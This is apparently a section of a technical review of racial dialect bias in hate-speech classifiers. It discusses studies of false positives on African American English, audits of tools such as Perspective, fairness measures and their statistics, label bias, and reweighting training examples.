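AAE speakers may use more of the words that classifiers flag. The B-word appears in 1.7% of black-aligned tweets and 0.5% of white-aligned ones, and the gap is wider for the N-word. A classifier could treat each word the same way for everybody and still flag AAE more often. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber ran the second experiment to test this. They expected the classifiers to flag the N-word more often when white-aligned users wrote it.

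The Davidson and Founta classifiers each flagged more than 99% of both the black-aligned and the white-aligned tweets that contained the word. The Davidson classifier labelled 57.8% of the black-aligned tweets "hate" and 41.8% "offensive", compared with 64.5% and 34.7% of the white-aligned tweets. The ratio of 1.20 for "offensive" therefore means that the classifier gave a larger share of the black-aligned tweets the milder label instead of "hate".

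The results for the B-word are similar, except that the Founta classifier labelled 7.4% of the black-aligned tweets hateful, compared with 2.7% of the white-aligned ones. The Davidson classifier's hate and offensive shares for this word add up to slightly more than 100%, so the figures for rare classes are a little unreliable.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber conclude that the disparities tend to persist among tweets with the same keyword. That holds for the Golbeck dataset and for sexism in the two Waseem datasets. For the Davidson and Founta datasets, the objection is mostly right about these two words, because both classifiers flag each word regardless of who writes it. But African Americans typically use the "-a" form innocently, so a classifier that always flags it still makes many of its mistakes on their posts.

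The N-word and B-word explain less than half of the gap between the classifier's labelling of black-aligned and white-aligned tweets. The Davidson classifier labelled 4.9% of black-aligned tweets and 1.9% of white-aligned tweets as hate, a difference of 3.0 percentage points. The N-word appears in 2.25% of black-aligned tweets, and the classifier labelled 57.8% of those as hate, which accounts for 1.3 points of the 4.9%. The same calculation for white-aligned tweets gives 0.1 points, so the word explains about 1.2 of the 3.0 points. For the "offensive" label, the two words together explain about 2 points of a 10.8-point gap.

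The researchers did not examine which other words contribute to the rest of the gap. Some of it could come from other swear words or from harmless dialect words like "finna". Some could also reflect a real difference, if the black-aligned tweets were more often toxic. The experiment can't rule this out because the test tweets had no toxicity labels.

### False positives and self-reported race

Sap and colleagues had labels for part of their test. They trained recurrent networks on the Davidson and Founta datasets and tested each one on the 15% of tweets they had set aside. The error rate for each label below is the share of tweets without that label, according to annotators, that the network wrongly gave it.

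| | AAE | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson: wrongly called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson: wrongly called harmless | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Davidson: accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Founta: wrongly called abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta: wrongly called normal | 4.2% | 30.5% |
| Founta: accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |

The false positive rate for "offensive" was five times as high for tweets in African American English (AAE) as for white-aligned tweets. Yet the Davidson classifier was more accurate on AAE, because almost all the AAE tweets in that dataset have a toxic label and the classifier rarely classified one as harmless.

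These rates are calculated as if the annotators' labels were correct. If an annotator wrongly labelled a harmless AAE tweet offensive and the classifier gave it the same label, the prediction counts as correct. The true FPR for AAE is therefore probably higher than 46.3%.

Sap and colleagues also ran their classifiers on tweets by survey participants who had reported their race. The Davidson classifier gave tweets by African American participants an average 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for tweets by white participants. The Founta classifier gave the two groups' tweets average probabilities of 10.8% and 7.4%, respectively, of being "abusive". These averages don't show how many tweets a platform would flag.

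Both ratios are about 1.5. When the researchers sorted a different collection of tweets with the dialect estimator, the ratios were slightly above 2. A smaller gap by race makes sense, since many tweets by Black authors contain no AAE. The survey result still matters because it doesn't rely on the estimator, which may use some of the same swear words as the classifiers. But the survey tweets had no toxicity labels either, so Sap and colleagues had to assume that the two groups' tweets were equally toxic on average.

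### Swear words and grammar

Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tried to find out which features of AAE cause classifiers to flag it. They fine-tuned BERT once on the Davidson dataset and once on the Founta dataset, using only about 50,000 of the Founta tweets because many of the others were no longer on Twitter. They then ran both classifiers on 50,000 tweets that the dialect estimator rated at least 90% likely to be AAE.

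To measure the effect of swearing, the researchers replaced swear words with milder words of similar meaning. They could do this for roughly 6,000 tweets, which they classified before and after the change. The table combines the two toxic classes of each dataset.

| Share flagged | Davidson classifier | Founta classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 AAE tweets | 29.4% | 25.3% |
| Tweets with swear words, original | 98.6% | 95.7% |
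| The same tweets, reworded | 66.0% | 56.5% |

Replacing the swear words removed a third of the Davidson classifier's flags and about 40% of the Founta classifier's. The largest relative change was in the Founta classifier's hateful class, which fell from 27.9% of the tweets to 5.5%. So the swear words have a large effect, but more than half of the reworded tweets were still flagged. Harris and colleagues describe the results for the reworded tweets as similar to those for AAE tweets overall, but the reworded tweets were flagged more than twice as often.

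Part of the remainder comes from imperfect rewording. When the researchers checked 50 tweets by hand, only 78% were free of swear words and kept their meaning. Some tweets were also real insults, and remained so with milder words. But both classifiers still flagged "Nah you my man bruh", a friendly remark in which "man" had replaced the N-word, so something other than a swear word was responsible in at least that case.

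Bose, Pandey and Fund (2023), in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated the swear-word experiment and broadly confirmed the effect, but found that its size depended on how they chose the replacement words.

Harris and colleagues tested the effect of grammar by listing words and phrases typical of four features of African American English, then comparing the tweets that contained them with the full set of 50,000. The Davidson classifier labelled 28.5% of the full set offensive.

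| Feature | Example | Tweets | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary verbs | "finna" | 4,169 | 28.3% |
| Habitual and similar markers | "he be" | 1,211 | 27.9% |
| Markers before the verb | "ain't" | 1,893 | 28.7% |
| Sentence structure, such as double negatives | "ain't nobody" | 138 | 25.4% |

None of the four features made much difference, and the Founta classifier's results were also close to its average. So the group that includes "finna" doesn't behave like the word in the toy example, at least when compared with other AAE tweets.

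That comparison is the weak point of the test, because every tweet in the set was already very likely to be AAE, and a tweet without "finna" may contain other dialect words or spellings. The result shows that these features don't add to the flag rate within AAE, but not whether AAE grammar raises the rate above that of white-aligned English. To test that, researchers would need to compare pairs of sentences that differ only in grammar, as Harris and colleagues recommend.

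### Audits of ready-made classifiers

All the studies above trained their own classifiers, but many websites and researchers use ready-made ones. Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, tested three of these: Perspective, the open-source classifier Detoxify, and a version of Detoxify meant to be less biased. They ran the classifiers on 500 tweets, on subtitles from YouTube film reviews, and on transcripts of interviews with African American and white speakers.

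The two sentences in one of their examples differ mainly in spelling. Perspective gave "I can't forget you" a toxicity score of 0.04 and "Cant fuhgit you" a score of 0.24, while Detoxify's score rose from 0.03 to 0.76. To look for a pattern beyond this pair, the team also counted how many expressions from a dictionary of Black American English each text contained. They then used a regression to separate the effect of these expressions from that of swear words, sexual words and grammar.

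In the tweets, AAE expressions raised Perspective's score when swearing was held constant. With both counts rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the coefficient was 0.22 for AAE expressions and 0.86 for swear words. For Detoxify, the coefficients were 0.18 and 0.95. Detoxify's less biased version showed a significant effect of AAE expressions in the film reviews and interviews but not in the tweets. The overall results changed little when the team left out all texts with swear words.

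This is some of the best evidence that swearing doesn't explain the whole gap, but the dictionary is a crude measure of dialect. White-aligned tweets contained an average of 1.04 of its expressions, not far below the 1.49 in AAE tweets. In the interviews, white speakers from Ohio used about as many per sentence as African American speakers. Many of the entries must be common outside AAE too, so the regression partly measures the effect of informal vocabulary in general.

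Ghimire's *How AI Fails* (2025) covers far more tweets but has fewer controls. It ran toxic-bert, a widely used BERT classifier fine-tuned on comments from a Jigsaw competition, on 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 white-aligned ones. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for the AAE tweets, 1.9 times the average of 0.148 for the white-aligned ones. The averages for "identity hate" were 0.046 and 0.005, a ratio of almost 9, although both scores are low. The median toxicity score for AAE was only about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets raised the average.

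Ghimire also reports a higher false positive rate for AAE at practically every threshold. But the tweets had no toxicity labels, so the calculation treats all 20,000 as harmless and counts any real abuse among them as a false positive. Ghimire sorted the tweets with the dialect estimator and did not control for swearing, so the test does not answer the objection about word use. It also covered only one classifier, whose developers now recommend a newer version.

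For the N-word, the evidence from ready-made tools is more consistent. Chance and colleagues collected Perspective's "identity attack" scores for their 100 posts containing the word. No post scored below 0.40, even one that paraphrased a song by the rapper Noname. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2021 test of four hate-speech detectors, two of them commercial, on harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs. The detectors classified only 18% to 40% of these sentences correctly, but were almost perfect on harmless sentences with ordinary profanity. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that training data contains many examples of friendly swearing but few of slurs used in a friendly way. This fits the toy example, in which harmless posts containing "finna" cancelled the word's weight.

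Platforms' own filters can have the same weakness. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) reports an audit of AutoMod, the chat filter of the streaming site Twitch, that used more than 107,000 comments but did not compare dialects. AutoMod missed up to 94% of the hateful messages in some datasets, but removed all of those messages once the researchers added slurs to them. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless comments that used sensitive words to teach or to empower.

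Perspective's toxicity scores were less correlated with dialect in everyday tweets than in hate-speech datasets. In December 2018, Sap and colleagues found a correlation of 0.45 between the scores and African American English in the Founta dataset, but only 0.06 in a random sample from the dialect estimator's tweet collection. For African American authors in the survey data, the correlation was 0.04. Hate-speech datasets contain far more abuse and swearing than ordinary Twitter, so results from them probably overstate the correlation in everyday use.

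Researchers have only a few weeks left to repeat such tests on Perspective. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says that the service's last day is December 31, 2026, that demand for a standalone tool has fallen, and that it won't directly help users move to another one. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) describe the closure as a loss of measurement infrastructure for research.

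## How unfairness and its accuracy cost are measured

Papers on reducing dialect bias usually report how much the gap in a classifier's results between African American English (AAE) and white-aligned English shrank, and how much accuracy the classifier lost. Both figures can be misleading. Researchers measure the gap in several ways, and a classifier can improve on one measure but not another. They normally measure accuracy against test labels that have the same bias as the training labels.

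### One classifier, several measures

If the platform lowered the threshold in the earlier invented test on 2,000 posts, the classifier would flag more posts of every kind.

| | AAE | White-aligned | AAE, lower threshold | White-aligned, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, flagged | 180 | 150 | 190 | 170 |
| Toxic, missed | 20 | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| Non-toxic, flagged | 160 | 20 | 240 | 80 |
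| Non-toxic, let through | 640 | 780 | 560 | 720 |

In the next table, a gap is the AAE rate minus the white-aligned rate, and a ratio is the AAE rate divided by the white-aligned rate.

| Measure | First threshold | Lower threshold | If equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (FPR) gap | 17.5 points | 20 points | 0 |
| FPR ratio | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| False negative rate (FNR) gap | −15 points | −10 points | 0 |
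| Flag-rate ratio | 2.00 | 1.72 | 1 |
| Ratio of posts left up | 0.80 | 0.76 | 1 |

The FPR ratio improves from 8 to 3, but the FPR gap widens because the platform now removes 80 more harmless AAE posts and only 60 more harmless white-aligned ones. The ratio falls because the white-aligned rate started so low that it grew by a larger factor.

The gap between two groups' flag rates can shrink while the ratio between them grows. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) ran several classifiers on tweets by authors who had stated their race. The standard classifier flagged 12.61% of tweets by African American authors and 7.24% of tweets by white authors, a gap of 5.37 points and a ratio of 1.74. For a classifier trained on only the hardest third of the data, the rates were 11.67% and 6.36%, so the gap fell slightly to 5.31 points while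 the ratio rose to 1.84. Readers can check both measures when a paper reports both groups' rates. The gap is probably more meaningful for users because it is the extra share of their posts that they lose.

The **FPR gap** is based on equal opportunity, a definition of fairness that Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). In their loan example, people who would repay should have the same chance of getting a loan whatever their group. In moderation, the favourable outcome is that a post stays up, so harmless posts should have the same chance of staying up in either dialect. That requires equal FPRs, which is why Xia and colleagues treat an FPR gap as a violation of the criterion. The original formula compares true positive rates, so using it unchanged with "toxic" as the positive class would compare rates of missed abuse instead. The FPR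 gap assumes that every harmless post in the test set is labelled non-toxic.

The **FNR gap** is the false negative rate (FNR) on African American English (AAE) minus the rate on white-aligned English. A negative gap means that the classifier misses a smaller share of abusive posts in AAE. Whether that favours AAE speakers depends on whether they wrote the abusive posts or received them. A classifier with equal false positive rates and equal FNRs across groups satisfies what Hardt and colleagues call equalized odds.

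The **flag-rate ratio** works on unlabelled tweets only if toxic posts are equally common in both groups, which Zhou and colleagues state as an assumption. Even then, equal flag rates, known as demographic parity, don't guarantee fair treatment. Suppose each group has 1,000 posts, 200 of them toxic, and a classifier flags exactly the 200 toxic white-aligned posts but picks 200 AAE posts at random. The ratio is 1, but about 160 of the flagged AAE posts are harmless and about 160 toxic ones stay up. Hardt and colleagues warn that this can happen unintentionally when there is little training data for one group, as is the case for harmless AAE.

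Xia and colleagues instead treated all 20,000 unlabelled tweets in an AAE sample as non-toxic, so every flag counted as a false positive. As a rough check, they searched for 20 hate words and found them in about 2% of the sample, compared with about 20% of the tweets in hate-speech datasets. Their baseline classifier called 16.4% of the sample offensive. If 3% of the tweets were toxic and the classifier caught all of them, its true FPR would be 13.9%, so the assumption introduces limited error. The bigger weakness is that a classifier that flags nothing gets a perfect score.

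**Disparate impact.** Halevy and colleagues use a pair of ratios:

DI(favourable) = share of AAE posts not flagged / share of white-aligned posts not flagged

DI(unfavourable) = share of AAE posts flagged / share of white-aligned posts flagged

The unfavourable ratio is the same as the flag-rate ratio. Values between 0.8 and 1.2 are treated as acceptable, a range that comes from employment testing. In the invented test, lowering the threshold improves the unfavourable ratio but worsens the favourable one.

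The two ratios can also differ greatly in size. For a BERT classifier trained on the Davidson dataset, the unfavourable ratio was 1.23, barely outside the range, while the favourable ratio was 0.10. Because 80% of the other tweets were labelled toxic, the unfavourable ratio could not go much above 1.25. When toxic labels are rare, the favourable ratio is the one that stays close to 1. On a combined dataset of hateful tweets, a BERT classifier had a favourable ratio of 0.99 and an unfavourable ratio of 1.23.

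The Davidson labels produce almost the same ratios without a classifier (0.98/0.80 = 1.23 and 0.02/0.20 = 0.10). Disparate impact can therefore detect skew that a classifier has copied from its labels, which error rates measured against those labels cannot do. It doesn't show whether the skew came from unfair annotators or from a search that found mostly abusive AAE.

**Correlation.** Zhou and colleagues also correlate each training tweet's AAE probability with its toxicity label, and find r = 0.41 in the Founta dataset. This correlation describes only the data. One of their filtering methods cut it to 0.36, but the classifier trained on the filtered data had the same 16.8% FPR on AAE tweets as before.

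Correlation also depends on how much AAE a dataset contains. If we classify each tweet as AAE or not using Halevy and colleagues' cut-off, their figures imply a correlation of about 0.15 for the Founta dataset and 0.19 for the Davidson dataset. But toxic labels are 58 percentage points more common on AAE tweets than on other tweets in the Founta data, and only 18 points more common in the Davidson data. The Founta correlation is lower because AAE makes up only 1.4% of the tweets.

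Apart from the correlation between dialect and label, all these measures depend on the threshold. The survey by Garg and colleagues lists several that do not. Most of them are based on AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. One variant compares harmless posts from the group of interest with toxic posts from everyone else, so it falls when harmless AAE posts score as high as toxic posts from everyone else.

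### Thirteen harmless tweets

Halevy and colleagues trained a word-count classifier and a BERT classifier on the Davidson dataset, and both had a false positive rate of 0.308 on tweets in African American English (AAE). Only 2.5% of the 502 AAE tweets in their test split, about 13 tweets, are labeled non-toxic, so each classifier wrongly flagged four tweets.

A 95% confidence interval shows how little four errors out of 13 can prove. The Wilson interval, which *meval* (2025), a toolbox for evaluating models, uses for accuracy and similar rates, is

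[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of posts and z is 1.96. For p = 4/13 and n = 13, it runs from 13% to 58%. BERT's FPR for white-aligned tweets was 10.8%. So the true rate for AAE could be barely higher than that, or five times as high.

The paper reports the word-count classifier's false positive rate (FPR) as 0.308 ± 0.000. The 0.000 is the standard deviation over ten training runs with different random seeds, all tested on the same 13 tweets. It is zero because the classifier made four errors in every run, and it doesn't measure how much the rate would vary on other tweets.

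Differences between methods are even smaller. Halevy and colleagues' method had an average FPR of 0.262, which means it wrongly flagged an average of 0.6 fewer harmless AAE tweets than plain BERT. On the Founta dataset, with 17 harmless AAE tweets in the test split, the improvement from 0.229 to 0.183 amounts to 0.8 of a tweet. Halevy and colleagues acknowledge the problem for the Davidson data, and they add disparate impact as a measure partly because it uses all 502 AAE tweets. Xia and colleagues also put little weight on their Davidson results, because only 49 of their AAE test tweets were non-toxic.

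*Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (Ethayarajh, 2020) derives confidence intervals for gaps between groups and applies them to a system that is 5 points more accurate on one group of sentences. Showing with 95% confidence that this gap is real takes 11,903 examples, 3.8 times as many as in WinoBias, then the largest dataset for that kind of bias. This estimate is pessimistic because it assumes the largest possible variance. Under the usual normal approximation, showing a gap between FPRs of 20% and 15% takes about 440 harmless posts in each dialect. The Davidson dataset has only about 100 in AAE, too few even if all of them are used for testing.

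More elaborate statistics can't make up for having too few tweets. Many researchers use bootstrapping, but *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that bootstrap intervals are unreliable for very small samples. If a classifier made no errors on 13 tweets, every redrawn sample would also have none, so the bootstrap interval for its error rate would run from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval would run from 0% to 23%.

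*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends publishing the number of examples in each group, the confidence intervals and the smallest gap that the test could have detected. A gap that isn't statistically significant in a small group should count as unresolved, not absent. Where a group is too small to test, the paper suggests using other evidence, such as which features the system relies on. The finding that two classifiers flag more than 99% of tweets with the N-word is evidence of this kind and doesn't depend on 13 tweets.

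### Which tweets count as AAE

The size of the AAE sample depends on how researchers use the dialect estimator. Halevy and colleagues use a 60% cut-off and find 1,265 AAE tweets in the Founta dataset, of which roughly 1,060 have a toxic label. Zhou and colleagues use a version of the same dataset and report 8,260 toxic AAE tweets in their training data alone.

The eightfold difference most likely comes from how an AAE tweet is defined. Zhou and colleagues report using either the dialect probability or the most probable dialect in their experiments. They don't specify which one gave the 8,260, but a count requires a yes-or-no decision, and the most probable dialect is the only such rule they describe. With four categories, the largest share can be just over 25%. A tweet with shares of 35% AAE, 30% white-aligned, 20% Hispanic and 15% other counts as AAE under this rule, but not at a 60% or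 80% cut-off.

This makes FPRs from different papers hard to compare. On the Founta dataset, the unmodified classifier had an FPR of 16.8% on AAE tweets in Zhou and colleagues' test and 22.9% in Halevy and colleagues'. Zhou and colleagues used a larger encoder, but their AAE group also includes many tweets with only slight traces of the dialect, which a classifier would presumably flag less often.

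A stricter cut-off gives a purer sample of the dialect but a much smaller one. At 80%, Halevy and colleagues had only 74 AAE test tweets left from the Davidson dataset and 7 from the Founta dataset. The tweets that no longer meet the cut-off join the comparison group, which probably explains why BERT's FPR for that group in the Davidson test rose from 10.8% to 11.4%.

At the 80% cut-off, every classifier trained on the Davidson dataset has a listed FPR of 0 for AAE. No AAE tweets labelled non-toxic were left to test, and the paper's appendix uses 0 for missing values as well as for real zeros. The word-count classifier flagged all 74 AAE tweets, so its FPR would have been 100% if even one of them had been labelled non-toxic.

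Even when a paper states its cut-off, that may not be enough to show how the team selected tweets. Xia and colleagues report a cut-off of 80% and describe their 49 non-toxic AAE tweets as less than 3% of the AAE tweets in the Davidson test set, which implies more than 1,600 AAE tweets in that set. Halevy and colleagues used the same cut-off and found 74 in a tenth of the Davidson dataset. The two teams can't have selected tweets in the same way, and a reader who wants to compare their results would have to rerun the code.

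### Accuracy against wrong labels

In a hypothetical set of 100 AAE tweets, 30 are toxic and 70 are harmless. Annotators label all the toxic ones correctly but also label 20 of the harmless ones toxic. The table compares three classifiers, first against these labels and then against whether the tweets are actually toxic.

| Classifier | Accuracy, FPR and FNR on the labels | True accuracy, FPR and FNR |
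|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80%, 0%, 40% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| Copies the labels | 100%, 0%, 0% | 80%, 29%, 0% |
| Flags the 20 mislabelled tweets and misses 20 toxic ones | 80%, 0%, 40% | 60%, 29%, 67% |

If bias has made 20% of a test set's labels wrong, a classifier that repeats every error scores 100%. Removing all the bias from that classifier would lower its measured accuracy to 80%, even though all its answers would then be correct. Zhou and colleagues caution that, in their own results, a classifier may do better on the test set by exploiting the biases in the labels.

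The fairness measures fail too. All three classifiers have a measured FPR of 0%, because FPR is calculated only on tweets labelled non-toxic, which excludes the 20 mislabelled ones. A classifier that copied every label would also satisfy equalized odds perfectly. Hardt and colleagues consider it an advantage that equalized odds always allows a perfectly accurate classifier, but "perfectly accurate" here means agreeing with every label.

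Xia and colleagues argue that FPRs measured on such data are lower bounds. This holds if the classifier flags tweets mislabelled as toxic at least as often as tweets labelled non-toxic, which is very likely after training on similar labels. But a classifier that doesn't reproduce the annotators' mistakes could have a true FPR below the measured one.

Halevy and colleagues interpret a higher FNR on AAE favourably, as a possible sign that a classifier has unlearned the annotators' bias. The first row of the table fits this interpretation, but the classifier in the last row has exactly the same scores and still flags every mislabelled tweet while missing two-thirds of the real abuse. Distinguishing the two classifiers requires new labels or somebody to read the tweets.

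Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how a model performs on AAE tweets when they are rare. If 20% of the AAE labels in the Founta dataset were wrong, correcting all of them would lower measured accuracy by only 0.3 points, since AAE is 1.4% of the data. Getting every AAE tweet wrong would lower it by 1.4 points. A paper's finding that its method has almost no effect on accuracy in the Founta data is therefore weak evidence about the method's effect on AAE. In the Davidson dataset, where AAE is about 20% of the tweets, correcting the same share of AAE labels would lower measured accuracy by 4 points.

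### When fairness costs accuracy and when it adds to it

The usual argument for a trade-off between fairness and accuracy is that a fairness requirement rules out some classifiers. Training looks for the classifier with the fewest errors, and the best one that meets the requirement can't have fewer errors than the best one overall.

The form of the solution shows where the cost comes from. Without any fairness requirement, the most accurate classifier flags a post if the probability of a toxic label, written η, is at least 0.5. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) restates a known result: under a fairness requirement, the most accurate classifier moves this threshold. It flags a post if

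η ≥ 1/2 + (λ/2) × w

where λ depends on how strict the requirement is, and w depends on the post and its group. Suppose 100 AAE posts each have a 60% probability of a toxic label, and a fairness requirement raises the threshold for AAE to 0.67. The classifier used to flag all 100 and disagree with 40 labels. Now it flags none of them and disagrees with 60.

But suppose annotators wrongly call a third of harmless AAE posts toxic. Then 40 of the 100 posts are actually toxic, and 20 of the 60 harmless ones have a toxic label. Flagging all 100 makes 60 real errors, and flagging none makes 40. The fairness requirement therefore lowers measured accuracy by 20 points but raises true accuracy by 20 points. In general, if annotators mislabel a share ν of harmless posts, a post is more likely toxic than not only when η is above (1 + ν)/2. For ν = 1/3 this is 0.67, so an engineer who cared only about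 true accuracy would choose the same threshold.

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, found the same reversal in simulations. They needed data with both true and biased labels, so they took records of criminal defendants, treated the existing labels as correct, and added biased ones at a chosen rate. They then trained classifiers on the biased labels, varying the weight given to equal rates of positive predictions across groups. Fairer classifiers were less accurate when measured on the biased labels but more accurate when measured on the true ones.

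That result assumes the true rates are equal in both groups, which the team arranged by discarding some records. With the original unequal rates, enforcing fairness reduced accuracy even against the true labels when label bias was small, and improved it only when label bias was large. For hate speech, the benefit therefore depends on AAE posts and white-aligned posts being toxic about equally often, which nobody has tested properly.

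Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved a stronger result under stricter conditions. In their model, the data for one group are missing some favourable examples, and some of the remaining ones have the wrong label. In moderation, this would happen if a keyword search missed harmless AAE posts and annotators labelled others toxic. They showed that, among classifiers that satisfy equal opportunity, the one with the fewest errors on the biased data is the best possible classifier on the true data. Demographic parity and equalized odds don't achieve this under such broad conditions.

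For example, suppose the best classifier leaves up 90% of harmless posts in both dialects, and annotators mislabel 400 of 1,000 harmless AAE posts at random. The 600 that keep their non-toxic label are a random sample, so the best classifier still leaves up 90% of them and satisfies the requirement. Without the requirement, training might produce a classifier that flags all AAE posts, because most of them now have a toxic label. The requirement discourages this because such a classifier would also have to flag all harmless white-aligned posts, which would produce far too many errors.

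The theorem requires equal true rates, limited label noise, a large unaffected group, and unlimited data. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) derives the result again, but its proof assumes there are no borderline cases (inputs with a middling probability of either label), and hate speech has many.

The condition least likely to hold for AAE is that annotators make mistakes at random. Suppose the 400 mislabelled posts are exactly the ones that contain a swear word. A classifier could then flag every AAE post with a swear word and have an FPR of zero on the biased data, because the other 600 posts contain none, but its true FPR would be 40%. Since annotators seem to react to particular words, enforcing equal opportunity on the existing labels probably corrects much less of the bias than the theorem implies.

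Tests on other kinds of data support some caution. In *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023) added both of Blum and Stangl's biases to training data on subjects such as credit and income, but did not change the test data. Many standard fairness methods became much less fair and less accurate as the bias grew. A simple logistic regression trained on the right data was often both fairer and more accurate than these methods. Reweighting the training examples was one of the few methods that stayed fairly stable.

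In Wick and colleagues' experiments, reweighting worked less well when the selection of training examples was skewed. It overcompensated and became unfair to the other group, as did a method that enforced equal rates on the training set. A method that enforced equal rates on representative unlabelled data stayed close to equal. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) explains such results theoretically and concludes that the right remedy depends on whether the bias came from labelling or from selection. The Davidson dataset has both kinds of bias, so equalising flag rates within it is risky, and it would be better to check those rates on a random sample of tweets.

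Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, avoided simulation by using records of 856 school students that included both people's guesses about how each student would do and the actual results. They trained classifiers on the guesses and tested them on the results, which are presumably less biased. In these tests, fairness and accuracy tended to rise together. An equivalent for hate speech would be a set of AAE tweets with both the original crowdworkers' labels and new ones from speakers of the dialect.

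### Missing real abuse

A classifier that flags less AAE may also leave more abuse online. Halevy and colleagues' results on a combined dataset labelled only for hate give the clearest sign of this. They compared plain BERT with a system in which a second classifier, trained on AAE, can reverse a flag on an AAE tweet.

| | BERT | With the second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.3% | 94.2% |
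| F1 | 0.522 | 0.516 |
| FPR, AAE | 3.5% | 0.8% |
| FNR, AAE | 52.4% | 79.5% |
| FNR, white-aligned | 53.4% | 54.9% |
| DI(unfavourable) | 1.23 | 0.45 |

Accuracy and F1 barely change, and the FPR on AAE falls by more than three-quarters. A paper that reported only those numbers could present this as an improvement with almost no downside. But the system now misses about four in five AAE tweets that annotators called hateful, up from about half. The test set has only around 50 such tweets, so the increase is roughly 13 tweets. Some of their labels are probably wrong, but the increase is still too large to dismiss as the model unlearning bias.

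Halevy and colleagues describe the result as bias in favour of African American English (AAE). It favours the people who wrote the tweets, but not anyone the tweets attacked.

Their list of errors from another test includes two tweets attacking Black people, one of which tells Haitians to kill themselves. The general classifier flagged both, but the dialect estimator wrongly classed them as AAE at the 60% cut-off, and the second classifier cleared them, perhaps because its training data contained few examples of anti-Black abuse. At an 80% cut-off, neither tweet would have counted as AAE, and the original flags would have stood.

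None of the dialect measures would reliably reveal missed abuse of Black users, because they group posts by the author's dialect. Such abuse can be written in any dialect, and much of it would fall in the white-aligned group. To measure the problem, researchers need test posts labeled by who is attacked. They can then compare the FNR on posts that attack Black people before and after any change meant to reduce dialect bias.

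## Reweighting training examples during fine-tuning

When annotators have labelled nearly every tweet with a certain phrase offensive, the few harmless ones have little influence on training. Reweighting gives them more influence by counting them several times in the loss, without changing the tweets or their labels.

*Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media* (Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2020) applied this idea to hate speech by weighting each tweet according to the phrases in it. Other researchers weight tweets by the combination of dialect and label. This method ignores the wording but requires a dialect estimate for every training tweet.

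### A method from fact-checking

The phrase method comes from *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019), which used FEVER, a dataset of claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia. A classifier has to decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient to decide. BERT trained on the claims alone got 61.7% right, compared with 33.3% for always guessing the same label. The people who wrote the false claims had often just added a negation, so 83% of the occurrences of "did not" were in refuted claims.

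Schuster and colleagues gave more weight to the claims that broke such patterns. This reduced the share for "did not" to 35%, close to an even split among three labels. They then wrote a test set in which every phrase appears equally often with each label. Reweighting raised BERT's accuracy on this set from 58.3% to 61.6%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims from 86.2% to 84.6%.

This gain is small given how thoroughly the reweighting changed the phrase counts. In a later comparison, *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) lists the reweighted BERT one point above plain BERT on the balanced test. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) reports a 9.8-point gain from a different method, which uses a second model trained only on the claims.

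Moving the method from fact-checking to hate speech also creates a problem. In fact-checking, the label should depend on the evidence, so it is safe to break every link between a claim's wording and its label. A hate-speech classifier, however, has only the post. Some phrases are common in offensive tweets because they are offensive, and the method weakens their link to the offensive label along with the unfair links.

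### Choosing the weights

Mozafari and colleagues begin by looking for two-word phrases that are strongly tied to a class. They rank the phrases by local mutual information:

LMI(w, c) = p(w, c) × log(p(c|w) / p(c))

Here p(w, c) is the share of all phrase occurrences in the dataset that are occurrences of phrase w in tweets of class c, p(c|w) is the share of w's occurrences that are in class c, and p(c) is the share of all phrase occurrences that are in class c. Multiplying by p(w, c) keeps very rare phrases from ranking highest.

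In a hypothetical dataset, 77% of the 100,000 phrase occurrences are in offensive tweets. One phrase occurs 200 times, 180 of them in offensive tweets, so its LMI is 0.0018 × ln(0.9/0.77), or about 0.00028. Another occurs only twice, both times in offensive tweets. That is a higher proportion than the first phrase's, but its LMI is about 0.000005, roughly a fiftieth as high.

The top phrases in the Davidson dataset contained slurs and sexist insults. In the Waseem dataset, the top phrases for racism were about Islam and Muslims, and those for sexism contained words like "women" and "feminism".

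The ranking shows where the problem is, but the weights come from a separate calculation. Each tweet i gets an extra weight α_i of zero or more, so it counts 1 + α_i times. The bias of phrase w towards class c is then

b(w, c) = total weight of the tweets in class c that contain w / total weight of all tweets that contain w

The software looks for the α values that minimise

sum over all phrases of the largest b(w, c) + λ × ‖α‖

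where ‖α‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared α values, and λ sets how heavily large weights are penalised. This happens before fine-tuning starts. During fine-tuning, the loss on each tweet is its usual cross-entropy multiplied by its weight:

loss = −(1 + α_i) × ln p(correct label)

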